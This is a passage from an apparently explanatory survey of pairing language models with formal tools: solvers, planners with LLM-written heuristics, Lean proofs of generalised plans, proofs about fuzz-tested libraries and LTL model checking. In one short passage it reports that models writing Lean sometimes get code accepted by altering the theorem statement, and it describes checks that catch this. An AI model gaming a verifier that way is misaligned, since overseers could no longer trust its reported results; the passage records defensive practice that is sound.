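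The core may not name every problem. If the museum is also closed that week, the traveller finds out only after they raise the budget and Z3 runs again. The core may also include demands unrelated to the conflict, because solvers don't always remove them. And the core comes from the formulas, so if the language model wrote $50 instead of $500, Z3 will report a conflict that isn't in the traveller's request.

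Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for a Christmas trip, most of them with more than one conflict. GPT-4 read the core, looked up alternatives and proposed changes for a simulated traveller to accept or reject. Some travellers accepted any change, while others refused to change one thing, such as the airline. Within ten rounds, an average of 79% of the requests ended in a feasible trip, compared with 64% when GPT-4 didn't see the core. Without the solver the figure was 25%, although that version had only one round. The core made no real difference for travellers who refused to change their budget (59% with it and 62% without).

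### Advising the search

A language model can also leave the task unchanged and write a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. Greedy search keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet examined. It takes the state with the lowest estimate, applies every action possible in that state, adds any new states to the queue and stops when a new state meets the goal.

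The truck and parcel start at A, and the parcel must reach C. With a perfect heuristic, greedy search examines four states, one for each step of the plan. A bad heuristic might count only the drives the truck needs to reach C and ignore the parcel. Driving to B then looks better than loading, so the search first tries driving the empty truck to B and on to C, where the road ends. It then returns to the state in which the truck has loaded at A and finds the same four-step plan from there, having examined six states instead of four.

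On a large task, a bad heuristic could add millions of states to the search, but it couldn't produce an invalid plan. The heuristic affects only the order of the queue, and the planner uses the domain model to work out which actions are applicable and whether a state meets the goal.

A heuristic can do worse damage by wrongly returning infinity. By convention, that value means the goal can't be reached from a state, so planners discard the state. If the heuristic returned infinity whenever the parcel was in the truck, the search would discard the only useful branch and report that no plan exists. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, therefore replace infinity with a large number, which sends the state to the back of the queue without deleting it. They prove that the search is then complete whenever the number of states is finite.

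Chen and colleagues build on a method that Corrêa and colleagues published earlier that year. A language model reads a domain and two sample tasks and writes a heuristic in Python. It does this ten times, and the heuristic that performs best on ten small tasks is kept. The planner then uses that heuristic on every new task in the domain without calling the model again.

The results are mixed. Chen and colleagues report that Corrêa and colleagues' heuristics solved 373 of 720 tasks, 90 in each of eight competition domains. Greedy search with the FF heuristic, which ignores delete effects, solved 297, and LAMA solved 400. Chen and colleagues' own heuristics solved 278 in the same domains. The two sets of heuristics ran in different planners and on different processors, so the heuristics alone may not explain the gap. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026),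 a language model wrote and repeatedly improved heuristics for use in any domain. The best one solved 368 of 720 tasks, against 352 for the strongest of 19 existing heuristics.

### What optimal plans need

Greedy search gives no guarantee about a plan's cost. The standard method for finding the lowest-cost plan is A*, which ranks each state by the cost of reaching it plus the estimated cost of getting from there to the goal. A* needs an admissible heuristic, meaning one that never overestimates the remaining cost.

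Suppose a direct road to the customer costs 10, and a route through a depot costs 3 to reach the depot and 3 more from there. If the heuristic estimates the remaining cost from the depot as 12, A* gives the depot a score of 15, tries the direct road first and returns a plan that costs 10. With any estimate of 3 or less, the depot scores 6 or less, and A* finds the cheaper route. In general, until A* finds a cheapest plan, some state on that plan is in the queue, and with an admissible heuristic its score is no higher than the plan's cost. Every more expensive plan has a higher score, so A* can't return one first.

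Chen and colleagues avoided A* because nothing guaranteed that their heuristics were admissible. Researchers have since found ways to guarantee admissibility. *LeanPlan* (2026) describes a planner that uses a heuristic written by a language model only if a computer has checked a proof that the heuristic is admissible. The proof covers the whole domain, and the planner tests whether each new task meets the proof's assumptions before searching.

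In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) make overestimates impossible by limiting what the language model decides. The model writes a program that chooses which facts to keep in a simplified version of the task, and the planner solves that version exactly. If the simplified task ignores where the truck is, delivering the parcel takes two steps, load and unload, instead of four. Removing facts never raises the cost of the best plan, so a poor choice can make the estimate too low but never too high. The planner combines the estimates from several simplified tasks by dividing each action's cost among them, to avoid counting any cost twice. The resulting heuristics matched the best general ones in several domains and took much less time per state.

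*LM-Landmarks* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) has the language model suggest landmarks, facts that must be true at some point in every plan. A planner can use them to estimate how much work remains. A false landmark could make the estimate too high, so the planner tests each suggestion first. The usual test removes every action that adds the suggested fact and checks whether the goal is still reachable when deletes are ignored. If the goal is unreachable even then, the fact is a landmark, because ignoring deletes makes goals easier to reach.

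For the parcel, in(parcel, truck) passes the test because the parcel can't move unless somebody loads it. at(parcel, B) fails because the truck can drive through B without unloading. The test also rejects some true landmarks. In a Spanner task with two nuts and two spanners, every plan must pick up both spanners, but the test ignores deletes, and without them one spanner is enough. Rejecting a true landmark only deprives the planner of a hint. Across eight domains, the tested landmarks raised the share of tasks solved by 7.5 percentage points over FF and 3.1 over LAMA, and cut the number of states searched by 41% and 37%, respectively.

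### Which guarantees survive a mistake

In the table, "valid", "finds a plan" and "cheapest" refer to the task the person had in mind. The table assumes that everything else is right, the number of states is finite, and the planner has enough time and memory.

| The language model's mistake | Every returned plan is valid | Finds a plan if one exists | Returned plan is the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
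| Task or constraints too permissive | No | No | No |
| Task or constraints too strict | Yes | No | No |
| Poor heuristic, greedy search | Yes | Yes | No, even with a good heuristic |
| Heuristic overestimates, A* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heuristic wrongly rules states out | Yes | No | No |
| Heuristic weak but admissible, A* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False landmark, caught by the test | Yes | Yes | Yes, with A* and an admissible heuristic |

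A planner given a task that is too permissive will usually return a plan, but the plan may fail. Of the errors in the table, only this one can lead the user to act on an invalid plan, so omitting a precondition or a demand is more dangerous than any bad advice about where to search.

### What direct proposals do better

All these methods need a complete formal task before the search can start, and ordinary requests often contain things that the formal language can't express directly. Guan and colleagues gave their household robot instructions such as bringing a fork and then a plate. A basic PDDL goal describes only the final state, in which both are on the table, so a modeller would have to add atoms that record the order. GPT-4's own plans followed the requested order every time, even when they were invalid for other reasons.

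The planner also did things that no person would, such as putting a knife down on a toaster, because nothing in the planning model ruled them out. GPT-4's plans were rarely this odd. A planner uses only the constraints somebody has written down, while a language model learns many unstated preferences from its training, though its plans aren't guaranteed to follow them.

Some tasks are hard to write in PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes tasks as ordinary Rust programs that compute the possible next states directly. A language model writes the heuristic, and a sound search uses it to find a plan. This considerably widens the range of tasks, but someone still has to write the program, and a mistake in it has the same effects as a mistake in PDDL.

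Search also takes time. Z3 needed 38 seconds on average for TravelPlanner's validation requests, excluding one request, and about 15 of the 1,180 requests in the two sets ran past the 30-minute limit. Writing the formal task can take more computation than the search. PDDLCoder's agent read about 173,000 tokens and wrote 33,000 per task, whereas the same model read 2,500 and wrote 7,400 when asked for a plan directly. But the direct method never solved a task with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest task tested.

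Where a domain model already exists, a user can combine a language model with a planner. The language model proposes a plan, VAL checks it, and Fast Downward takes over if the first few proposals fail. Every resulting plan is valid for the domain model. When the language model's proposal passes, the plan probably also avoids actions that the domain model allows but common sense rules out, such as putting a knife on a toaster.

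## Proofs that cover every case: general plans and programs

VAL checks one plan for one task. A firm that plans a new delivery every morning has to run VAL every morning, and on some mornings it may not have a valid plan before the truck has to leave. The firm could instead use a program that works out a plan from each day's task, and prove once that the program returns a valid plan for every task it will ever receive. This takes a mathematical proof, because the number of possible tasks is unlimited and testing can't cover them all. Until recently, writing such a proof took so much expert work that few people tried.

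### A three-line program

A proof about a program starts from two statements. The precondition describes the inputs that the program has to handle, and the postcondition describes what must be true of its output. Suppose a firm has n parcels to deliver and each truck holds c of them. This program works out how many trucks to send:

```
full := n / c                  (whole-number division, rounding down)
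left := n - full * c
return full if left = 0, otherwise full + 1
```

The precondition is that n and c are whole numbers with n ≥ 0 and c ≥ 1. The postcondition is that the result, t, is enough trucks to hold all the parcels, so t × c ≥ n, and that one fewer would not be enough, so (t − 1) × c < n.

A verification tool combines the code with these statements and derives proof obligations, which are formulas that must all be true for the program to be correct. This program has three:

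1. The first line never divides by zero. The precondition c ≥ 1 settles this.
2. If left = 0, the postcondition holds for t = full. In this case t × c = n, so everything fits, and (t − 1) × c = n − c, which is less than n because c ≥ 1.
3. If left > 0, the postcondition holds for t = full + 1. Rounding down always leaves a remainder smaller than c, so t × c = n − left + c is more than n, and (t − 1) × c = n − left is less than n.

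That is a complete proof, and it covers every pair of numbers that meets the precondition. Compare it with a test. For 20 parcels and trucks that hold 6, the program returns 4, which is right. A careless version that always returns full + 1 also gives 4, and it passes every test in which the parcels don't divide evenly. An attempt to prove the careless version correct breaks down at the second obligation, where (t − 1) × c equals n instead of being smaller. The failed proof points to the case that the programmer forgot. (If the postcondition had only its first part, the careless version would be provably correct, and the firm would sometimes send an empty truck.)

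Proofs about programs with loops also need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass through the loop keeps true. The invariant is therefore true when the loop ends, however many passes there were.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 189 programming tasks with statements of this kind. One task is to remove the element at position k from a list. The precondition requires k to be smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with the elements before position k unchanged and the later ones moved one position earlier. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 73% of the tasks but produced a correct proof in only 4.9% of single attempts.

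### A small checker for long proofs

Those tasks are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Programmers usually use types to prevent mistakes such as multiplying a number by a name. Lean also treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something is true of every number n is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n, so a finite text can cover infinitely many cases.

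Lean's kernel checks a proof by confirming that every function in it receives arguments of the right type. This is routine work, even when the proof is ingenious. People and language models rarely write the underlying values themselves. They write tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on n", and Lean runs these to construct the values. If a tactic has a bug and constructs a wrong value, the kernel rejects that value.

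Kleppmann (2025) therefore argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. A model can try again until the kernel accepts a proof. This resembles the loop of proposing and checking plans, with the kernel as the hard critic.

The kernel also removes the need for anyone to read the proof. In 2026 Claude produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is more than 2. The proof took 11 days and has 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform that Claude used. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A sceptic who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement of the final theorem and the definitions it uses.

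### From PDDL to Lean

A generalised plan is a program that takes any planning task of a given kind and returns a plan for it. In earlier work, Stein and other collaborators had language models write generalised plans in Python, and the programs solved every test task in 14 domains. People had to check by hand whether the programs would solve every possible task. Stein and colleagues automated this check in September 2026 by having GPT-5.6-Sol write both the program and its proof in Lean.

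The Spanner domain is a good example. A worker called Bob follows a one-way path from a shed to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner can be used only once. The paper's smallest example has two nuts, two spanners and two locations between the shed and the gate.

A Python converter translates PDDL into Lean, which the proofs require. It follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. It gives every object a number, so that Bob is 0, the shed is 7 and the first location is 5. Each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false. The function for links returns true for (7, 5), because a path leads from the shed to the first location, and false for any pair that the PDDL file doesn't list. The functions for goals can also return "none", for atoms that can be either true or false at the end. The goal gives "none" for Bob's position, because he may finish anywhere.

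Each action becomes two functions. The first tests the action's preconditions. For Bob walking from 7 to 5, it tests that Bob is at 7, a link leads from 7 to 5, and all three numbers stand for the right kinds of thing. The second returns the new state, in which Bob is at 5 instead of 7 and everything else is unchanged.

Two more functions extend this to whole plans. One tests whether every action is applicable. The other computes the final state. It applies actions even if their preconditions fail, so a plan has to pass the first test as well as reach the goal.

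### The theorem

Call the program "solve". Given an initial state s and a goal g, it returns a list of actions π = solve(s, g). The theorem that GPT-5.6-Sol had to prove is:

for every s and g, if s is a valid initial state and g is a valid goal for s, then π is applicable from s, and running π from s leads to a state that satisfies g.

In symbols, with s[π] for the state that π leads to from s:

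∀s ∀g: Init(s) ∧ Goal(s, g) → Applicable(π, s) ∧ s[π] ⊨ g

Init and Goal do the work of a precondition. Without them the theorem would be false, because some tasks have no solution. With two nuts and one spanner, for example, no program could return a valid plan. The constraints for Spanner therefore include these:

- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- Links connect only locations, and no chain of links leads from a location back to itself.
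- Every nut is loose at the start, and the goal is to tighten every nut.

A proof of the theorem also shows that every task meeting the constraints can be solved, because the program solves it. In a domain where it is hard to tell which tasks are solvable, suitable constraints are just as hard to write. Stein and colleagues left out the Minigrid and Visitall domains for that reason.

### Why the Spanner program always works

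The program that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for Spanner is about a hundred lines long and follows a simple strategy. At each location, Bob picks up every usable spanner and then walks to the next location. When no link leads further, he tightens the nuts one at a time, each with a different spanner. For the small example, this gives a seven-step plan of three walks, two pick-ups and two tightenings.

Some branches of the program would produce a bad plan if they ever ran. When Bob reaches a loose nut and has no usable spanner, the program skips that nut. The program also limits how far Bob can walk, partly because Lean has to check that every function finishes. The limit is the total number of objects in the task, and Bob would stop short of the gate if he reached it too early. A proof has to show that Bob never skips a loose nut for lack of a spanner and never stops short of the gate.

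In outline, the path never returns to a location, so Bob makes fewer walks than there are locations. There are at least as many objects as locations, so the limit never stops him before the gate. The constraints put every usable spanner on the path, and he picks up each one he passes, so he has all of them when he arrives. Each tightening then uses up one spanner and one nut. Since there were at least as many spanners as nuts at the start, there is always a spanner left for each remaining nut.

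A person can follow this in a minute. For the version that Lean accepts, GPT-5.6-Sol had to write 46 lemmas, theorems and definitions, on top of the 104 in its prompt. The Lean version has to state, for instance, that walking doesn't change which spanners Bob is carrying.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a short plan. Given one nut and a hundred spanners, Bob picks up all hundred, and the proof is still correct.

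### Twelve domains out of thirteen

GPT-5.6-Sol first wrote the program, and Lean had to accept the code. The program then had to solve six small tasks, with VAL checking the plans. The first version passed in ten of the 13 domains, and the second version passed in the other three.

The model then tried to write the whole proof at once. Whenever Lean found an error, the model received the error message and rewrote the entire proof. This worked for seven domains. For the other six, the model's initial response was that the proof was too complex to write at once, so the researchers had it sketch the proof as a series of lemmas, some still unproved. Lean checked the pieces one at a time, and the model repaired faulty ones without changing those Lean had accepted. This produced proofs for five of the six domains.

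| Domain | How the model wrote the proof | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | one piece | 3 | 9 |
| Ferry | one piece | 3 | 12 |
| Hiking | one piece | 2 | 12 |
| Grippers | one piece | 3 | 13 |
| Delivery | one piece | 3 | 13 |
| Logistics | one piece | 3 | 20 |
| Satellite | one piece | 4 | 27 |
| Miconic | lemma by lemma | 11 | 25 |
| Blocksworld | lemma by lemma | 24 | 30 |
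| Goldminer | lemma by lemma | 36 | 47 |
| Spanner | lemma by lemma | 36 | 49 |
| Rovers | lemma by lemma | 45 | 54 |

The twelve domains together took just over five hours, mostly for the proofs. In Spanner, the program took under four minutes and the proof about 46 minutes. Rovers is the most interesting success because it is the only one of the 13 domains where no one had already proved by hand that a generalised plan was complete. Previous automatic methods had handled only much simpler cases, such as Logistics with a single vehicle.

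Although the model never finished a proof for Transport, its program solved every task in the easy and medium test sets from the 2023 planning competition. The program may well be complete, but the failed proof attempt doesn't show whether it is.

### What people supplied and what they have to trust

GPT-5.6-Sol received a pseudocode strategy for each domain, taken from the earlier work with Python programs. The researchers had checked these strategies and revised some of them. They also left out Beluga, a domain in which language models struggle to find any strategy. The result of 12 out of 13 is therefore evidence of how well the model writes programs and proofs when it is given a good strategy.

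People also wrote the constraints, guided by the programs that generate benchmark tasks, and supplied state invariants such as "every nut is either loose or tightened". The invariants follow from the initial state and the actions, but stating them meant the model didn't have to find them. The model then proved that no action breaks them.

Anyone who relies on one of these programs has to accept several things without a proof in Lean:

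- **The constraints and invariants.** They must be true of the tasks that the user actually has. If a task breaks one of them, the theorem does not apply to it.
- **The converter.** Stein and colleagues argue on paper that it preserves the meaning of PDDL. Applying an action in PDDL and converting the result gives the same state as converting first and applying the action in Lean, and by induction the same is true of a whole plan. But no proof assistant has checked that argument, or the Python code.
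- **Lean.** The kernel must be sound. The Ethereum Foundation, listing what has to be right behind another verification in Lean, adds that people who run a Lean program also rely on the software that executes it.

A converter that works by fixed rules is easier to trust than a language model doing the same job. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that fixing a bug in a translation rule repairs every translation that uses the rule, whereas correcting a model's translation repairs only that one. They also recommend running the original and the translation on the same inputs and comparing the results. Stein and colleagues did something close to this when they used VAL to check plans from the Lean version against the PDDL for the six small tasks in each domain.

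Language models writing Lean sometimes get code accepted without proving the intended theorem, for example by changing its statement. Stein and colleagues therefore compared the theorem in the finished file with the required wording, and rejected code that could change how Lean reads the rest of the file. They also allowed no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones, and had a separate checker verify the complete proof from scratch. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about two collections of machine-written proofs, describes a similar precaution. The theorem statements are in a separate directory, tools compare each finished proof with them, and human experts can approve the statements.

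### Proofs about ordinary software

Most programs don't return plans, and most were written with no thought of proof. Proving things about them used to take a great deal of work. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, has eight times as many lines of proof as of program, according to the blog of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification (Dafny, 2025). seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of C, but its proof took about 20 person-years. Tolmach and Klaus describe the proof as showing that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input.

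Language models have sharply reduced the time these proofs take. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a proof about part of a compiler that took about 96 hours with a language model. A comparable proof had taken experts several months. The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), in which Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use for jobs such as reading a file format.

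The project began with existing tests. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that by late 2024 the service had helped fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. Each fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The test succeeds if the program doesn't crash on that string.

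A fuzz test is easy to turn into a theorem, because only the inputs have to change. Instead of "the program doesn't crash on this string", the theorem is

for every string x of less than 64 megabytes, the test program run on x exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a program that exits normally has not crashed, had a memory error or failed an assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code). The number of strings the theorem covers has more than 150 million digits.

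OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the rest of the method. Software converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote proofs about the programs, which had been compiled to RISC-V processor instructions, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines.

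As with the careless truck program, trying to prove a false theorem exposed the mistake. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in the XML library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Some libraries therefore have a proof only for the repaired version, and anyone still running the old one has no guarantee.

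A proof about compiled instructions covers any bugs the compiler introduced, which a proof about C source code doesn't cover. But most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors, and compiling the same library for another kind of processor produces a different program, which the theorem doesn't apply to. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof for one complete program on x86, the processor family that most PCs use and that is considerably harder to describe formally than RISC-V.

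The guarantee has other limits. It covers 239 entry points, about two per library, and excludes code that no fuzz test reaches. The test programs run on a single thread, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once. They also exclude strings of 64 megabytes or more. Finally, the guarantee depends on the formal models of the processor and the Linux operating system matching the real ones.

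The most important limit is that a proof covers only the property it states. An image library could exit normally on every input and still turn every picture upside down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, deals with this kind of error, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect, and somebody has to write the rules down before a proof can rule them out. For some software, the rules are already written. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, implements the format's published standard.

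"No crash" was still a sensible choice because nobody had to write a specification for each of the 123 libraries, and hardly anyone would dispute that a library shouldn't corrupt memory.

### Testing, checking outputs and proving the program

The firm with the trucks now has three ways of gaining confidence in a program that writes its plans.

| | Testing the program | Checking every output | Proving the program |
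|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The program was right on the inputs tried | This output is right | Every output is right, for inputs that meet the precondition |
| When the work happens | Before use | At every use | Before use |
| On an input the program can't handle | A wrong output may go unnoticed | The user learns that the output is wrong | The precondition excludes the input |
| What people must write | Test inputs and a way to judge the results | A checker and a formal task | A specification and a proof |

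Testing is weakest against rare triggers. Suppose a library fails only when the input begins with one particular sequence of eight bytes. Testing a billion random inputs per second would take centuries to find it. Fuzzers do much better than random guessing because they favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, but an attacker who reads the code can construct the sequence directly.

Checking every output works well for plans because a plan does nothing until somebody carries it out, so VAL can reject a faulty plan before it has any effect. A buffer overflow does its damage while the program is still running, so checking the program's output is too late. For errors of this kind, the options are testing, proof and measures that contain the damage.

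Where outputs are cheap to check, a proof mostly buys availability. The firm knows in advance that a valid plan will be there every morning. How soon that pays depends on what happens when there isn't one. Suppose the proof costs $2,000, mainly for a person's time in writing the constraints, and the unproved program fails on one task in 1,000. If VAL catches each failure and a planner takes over at a cost of $20, the proof pays for itself after 100,000 plans. If nobody checks the plans and each failure costs $500, it pays after 4,000. (The figures are invented.)

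VAL is still worth running with a proof, because it catches mistakes in the converter or in the software that runs the Lean program, which the proof doesn't cover. It also helps with tasks outside the constraints, where the program may still return a valid plan.

A proof is easier to justify for a widely used library, even if it takes a lot of work. The library runs an enormous number of times, often on files from strangers, and the failure rate on ordinary inputs hardly matters if an attacker can choose the input. But a proof about a compiled program covers only that version, so every new release needs a new or repaired proof. The seL4 proof took years to write, and few software teams could have repeated that work with each update.

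A general proof is rarely worth attempting for a one-off request. A family planning one trip to Myrtle Beach needs only one valid itinerary, so a program that could plan every such trip wouldn't help them any further.

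## Rules about the order of events: temporal logic and model checking

A valid plan reaches the goal, but a delivery firm also has rules about what happens on the way. For instance, the truck must not move with its doors open, and somebody must weigh the parcel before the truck leaves A. A plan can break both rules and still get the parcel to C.

Whoever writes the domain model can build such rules into it. For the weighing rule, they would add an atom that records the weighing and make that atom a precondition of driving. But every new rule then requires editing the actions, and a rule that concerns several actions is spread across all of them. Temporal logic expresses each rule as one formula, without changing the actions.

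### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. A formula is true or false at a particular moment in the sequence, and it can refer to later moments. Besides "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), LTL has four operators:

- **X p** ("next"): p is true at the next moment.
- **F p** ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- **G p** ("always"): p is true now and at every later moment.
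- **p U q** ("until"): q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi defines "eventually" (F) and "always" (G) in terms of "until" (U). F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for "¬F¬p", meaning that p never fails.

With the atoms driving, shut, weighed and delivered, the firm can write:

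- G(driving → shut): the doors are always shut while the truck is driving.
- F delivered: the parcel is eventually delivered.
- ¬driving U weighed: the truck doesn't drive until somebody has weighed the parcel.

Without the G, "driving → shut" applies only to the first moment. The "until" formula also requires the weighing to happen, so a truck that stays at A forever breaks the rule if nobody ever weighs the parcel.

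Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, because it was designed for programs that keep running. To apply it to a run that ends, Vardi treats the last state as repeating forever. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi study the version for finite sequences, which suits plans better. The two versions can give different results at the end of a plan, because "there is a next moment" is always true in an infinite sequence but false at the last moment of a finite one.

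### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction formally in *Defining Liveness*.

- P is a **safety** property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- P is a **liveness** property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

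G(driving → shut) is a safety property. If the truck leaves A with its doors open, it violates the rule at that moment, and shutting them at B doesn't undo the violation. F delivered is a liveness property. Even if the truck has been standing at B for a week, the driver could still deliver the parcel tomorrow. Only a complete run can violate F delivered, such as one in which the truck waits at B forever, or a finished plan that leaves the parcel in the truck.

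The definition covers every sequence of states, including those the truck can't produce. If the truck leaves A without the parcel, the one-way roads make delivery impossible. The rule F delivered is still a liveness property, because the impossibility comes from the roads, which are not part of the rule.

Some rules combine safety and liveness. The formula ¬driving U weighed forbids driving before the weighing, which is safety, and requires the weighing to happen, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Proofs of safety use an invariant, like the proofs about loops, while proofs of liveness use a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of roads left between the truck and C.

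A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A violation of "delivered within ten steps" can be identified at the tenth step, so a firm that wants to know when a rule has been broken should set a deadline.

### How a model checker finds a bad run

To check a fixed sequence of actions, a program can simply go through the states and evaluate the formula. Model checking is more useful when a plan has branches. Suppose the plan tells the driver to look for mail at B and pick up any that is there:

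| State | Situation | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At A, doors open, parcel loaded | 2 |
| 2 | At A, doors shut | 3 |
| 3 | Driving to B, doors shut | 4 |
| 4 | At B, doors shut | 5 without mail, 6 with mail |
| 5 | Driving to C, doors shut | 8 |
| 6 | At B, doors open, picking up mail | 7 |
| 7 | Driving to C, doors open | 8 |
| 8 | At C, doors open, parcel delivered | 8 |

Tripakis (2019), in *LTL Model Checking*, describes the standard method. Applied to the rule about the doors, it goes like this:

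1. **Turn the plan into a graph of states.** The table above is such a graph, with labels that show which atoms are true in each state.
2. **Negate the rule and turn it into an automaton.** The negation is F(driving ∧ ¬shut), which is true of exactly the runs that break the rule. Its automaton is a small machine with two states, "fine" and "broken". It starts in "fine", moves to "broken" when it reads a state in which the truck is driving with its doors open, and stays there. It accepts a run if it is in "broken" infinitely often.
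3. **Combine the graph and the automaton.** Each state of the combined graph is a pair, such as (4, fine). Without mail, the plan continues to (5, fine) and (8, fine). With mail, it continues to (6, fine), (7, broken) and (8, broken).
4. **Search for a reachable loop that contains an accepting state.** Here (8, broken) leads back to itself, so the run 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, … is possible under the plan and breaks the rule.

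That run is a counterexample. It shows that the driver forgets to shut the doors after picking up mail, which a trial on a day without mail would not have revealed. Once the plan includes shutting the doors before state 7, the search finds no such loop, which proves that every run of the plan obeys the rule.

The method negates the rule because finding one bad run is a simple search. Vardi points out that negating the formula first also takes much less computation than building an automaton for the rule and then inverting that automaton.

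The same steps work for liveness. The negation of F delivered is G¬delivered, which no run satisfies because both branches reach state 8. But if the plan lets the driver wait at B while traffic is bad, state 4 also leads back to itself. The checker then returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, … as a counterexample, and the modeller has to add the assumption that traffic jams end.

A counterexample can help repair a plan. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), a language model writes an agent's plan as restricted Python code. The system turns the code into a graph and checks the graph against security rules before any tool runs. One example plan isolates something without first getting the approval the policy requires. If an agent can get that approval, the planner can use the failed check to add the missing step.

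### When the graph is too large

Checking time grows at most linearly with the size of the graph and exponentially with the length of the rule. Vardi considers this reasonable because rules are usually short. The size of the graph tends to be the bigger problem because each independent part multiplies it, which researchers call state explosion. One truck with the plan above has eight states, but ten such independent trucks have 8¹⁰, or more than a billion.

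Dantas and colleagues found no study that used model checking on agents' tasks of realistic length, such as software repairs with hundreds of actions. Branches and events that can happen in any order make checking harder because they increase the number of possible states. Length alone need not be an obstacle, since a fixed sequence of 500 actions passes through only 501 states. Checking the whole graph in advance also requires knowing it beforehand, but most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

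Bounded model checking reduces the work by looking only for counterexamples of up to k steps. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, explain how it turns the search into a single logical formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Rule(s₀, …, sₖ)

The formula is true when s₀ is an initial state, each state can follow the one before it, and the sequence breaks the rule. A solver looks for states that make it true. In the truck example, the violation occurs after five steps, so a search finds it with k = 5 but not with k = 4. A bounded search that finds nothing therefore proves only that the rule holds for the first k steps, which is enough if the plan always finishes by then.

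### Rules from ordinary users

Few people can write LTL, so several systems have a language model do it. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) does this for everyday planning, such as cooking a dinner with several dishes or scheduling a busy week. GPT-4 writes the plan and extracts rules from the user's request. It fits each rule to a template for one of six categories, such as fixed times or sequential order, and translates the result back into English for the user to confirm. GPT-4 also translates the plan into the language of the model checker PRISM. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

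Users can also set each rule's strictness with a slider. The system checks only a sample of the rules, and a less strict rule is less likely to be included. A plan can therefore pass without being checked against a rule whose strictness is set to 50%.

Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions, and rated each on seven-point scales. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for output quality (p = 0.0013), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), but not for ease of use. Removing the step in which users confirm the rules also lowered all three ratings, and five people gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it kept getting their rules wrong.

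These are opinions about the plans, and the study didn't report how many plans were correct. The rules can also be weaker than they look. For example, the template for a dinner party on Wednesday at six uses "eventually", so a party on Friday would satisfy it.

*U-Define*, the successor to VeriPlan, drops the templates and lets a language model translate any rule. In a letter-by-letter comparison with human versions, 36 translated rules were on average 83% similar, and translated plans were 97% similar. Six of the twelve users in a study were frustrated because the system had misread a rule or missed a violation. One called a repeatedly missed rule "a deal breaker". Each check also took about three minutes, which discouraged people from refining their rules.

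### A sound checker in an unsound pipeline

Ramani and colleagues measured how often a pipeline of this kind gives the right verdict. They used valid and invalid plans from PlanBench, described in English. A language model turned each plan into a state graph for the model checker NuSMV, including the preconditions and effects of every action, and wrote the goal as an LTL formula, F(goal). NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans directly.

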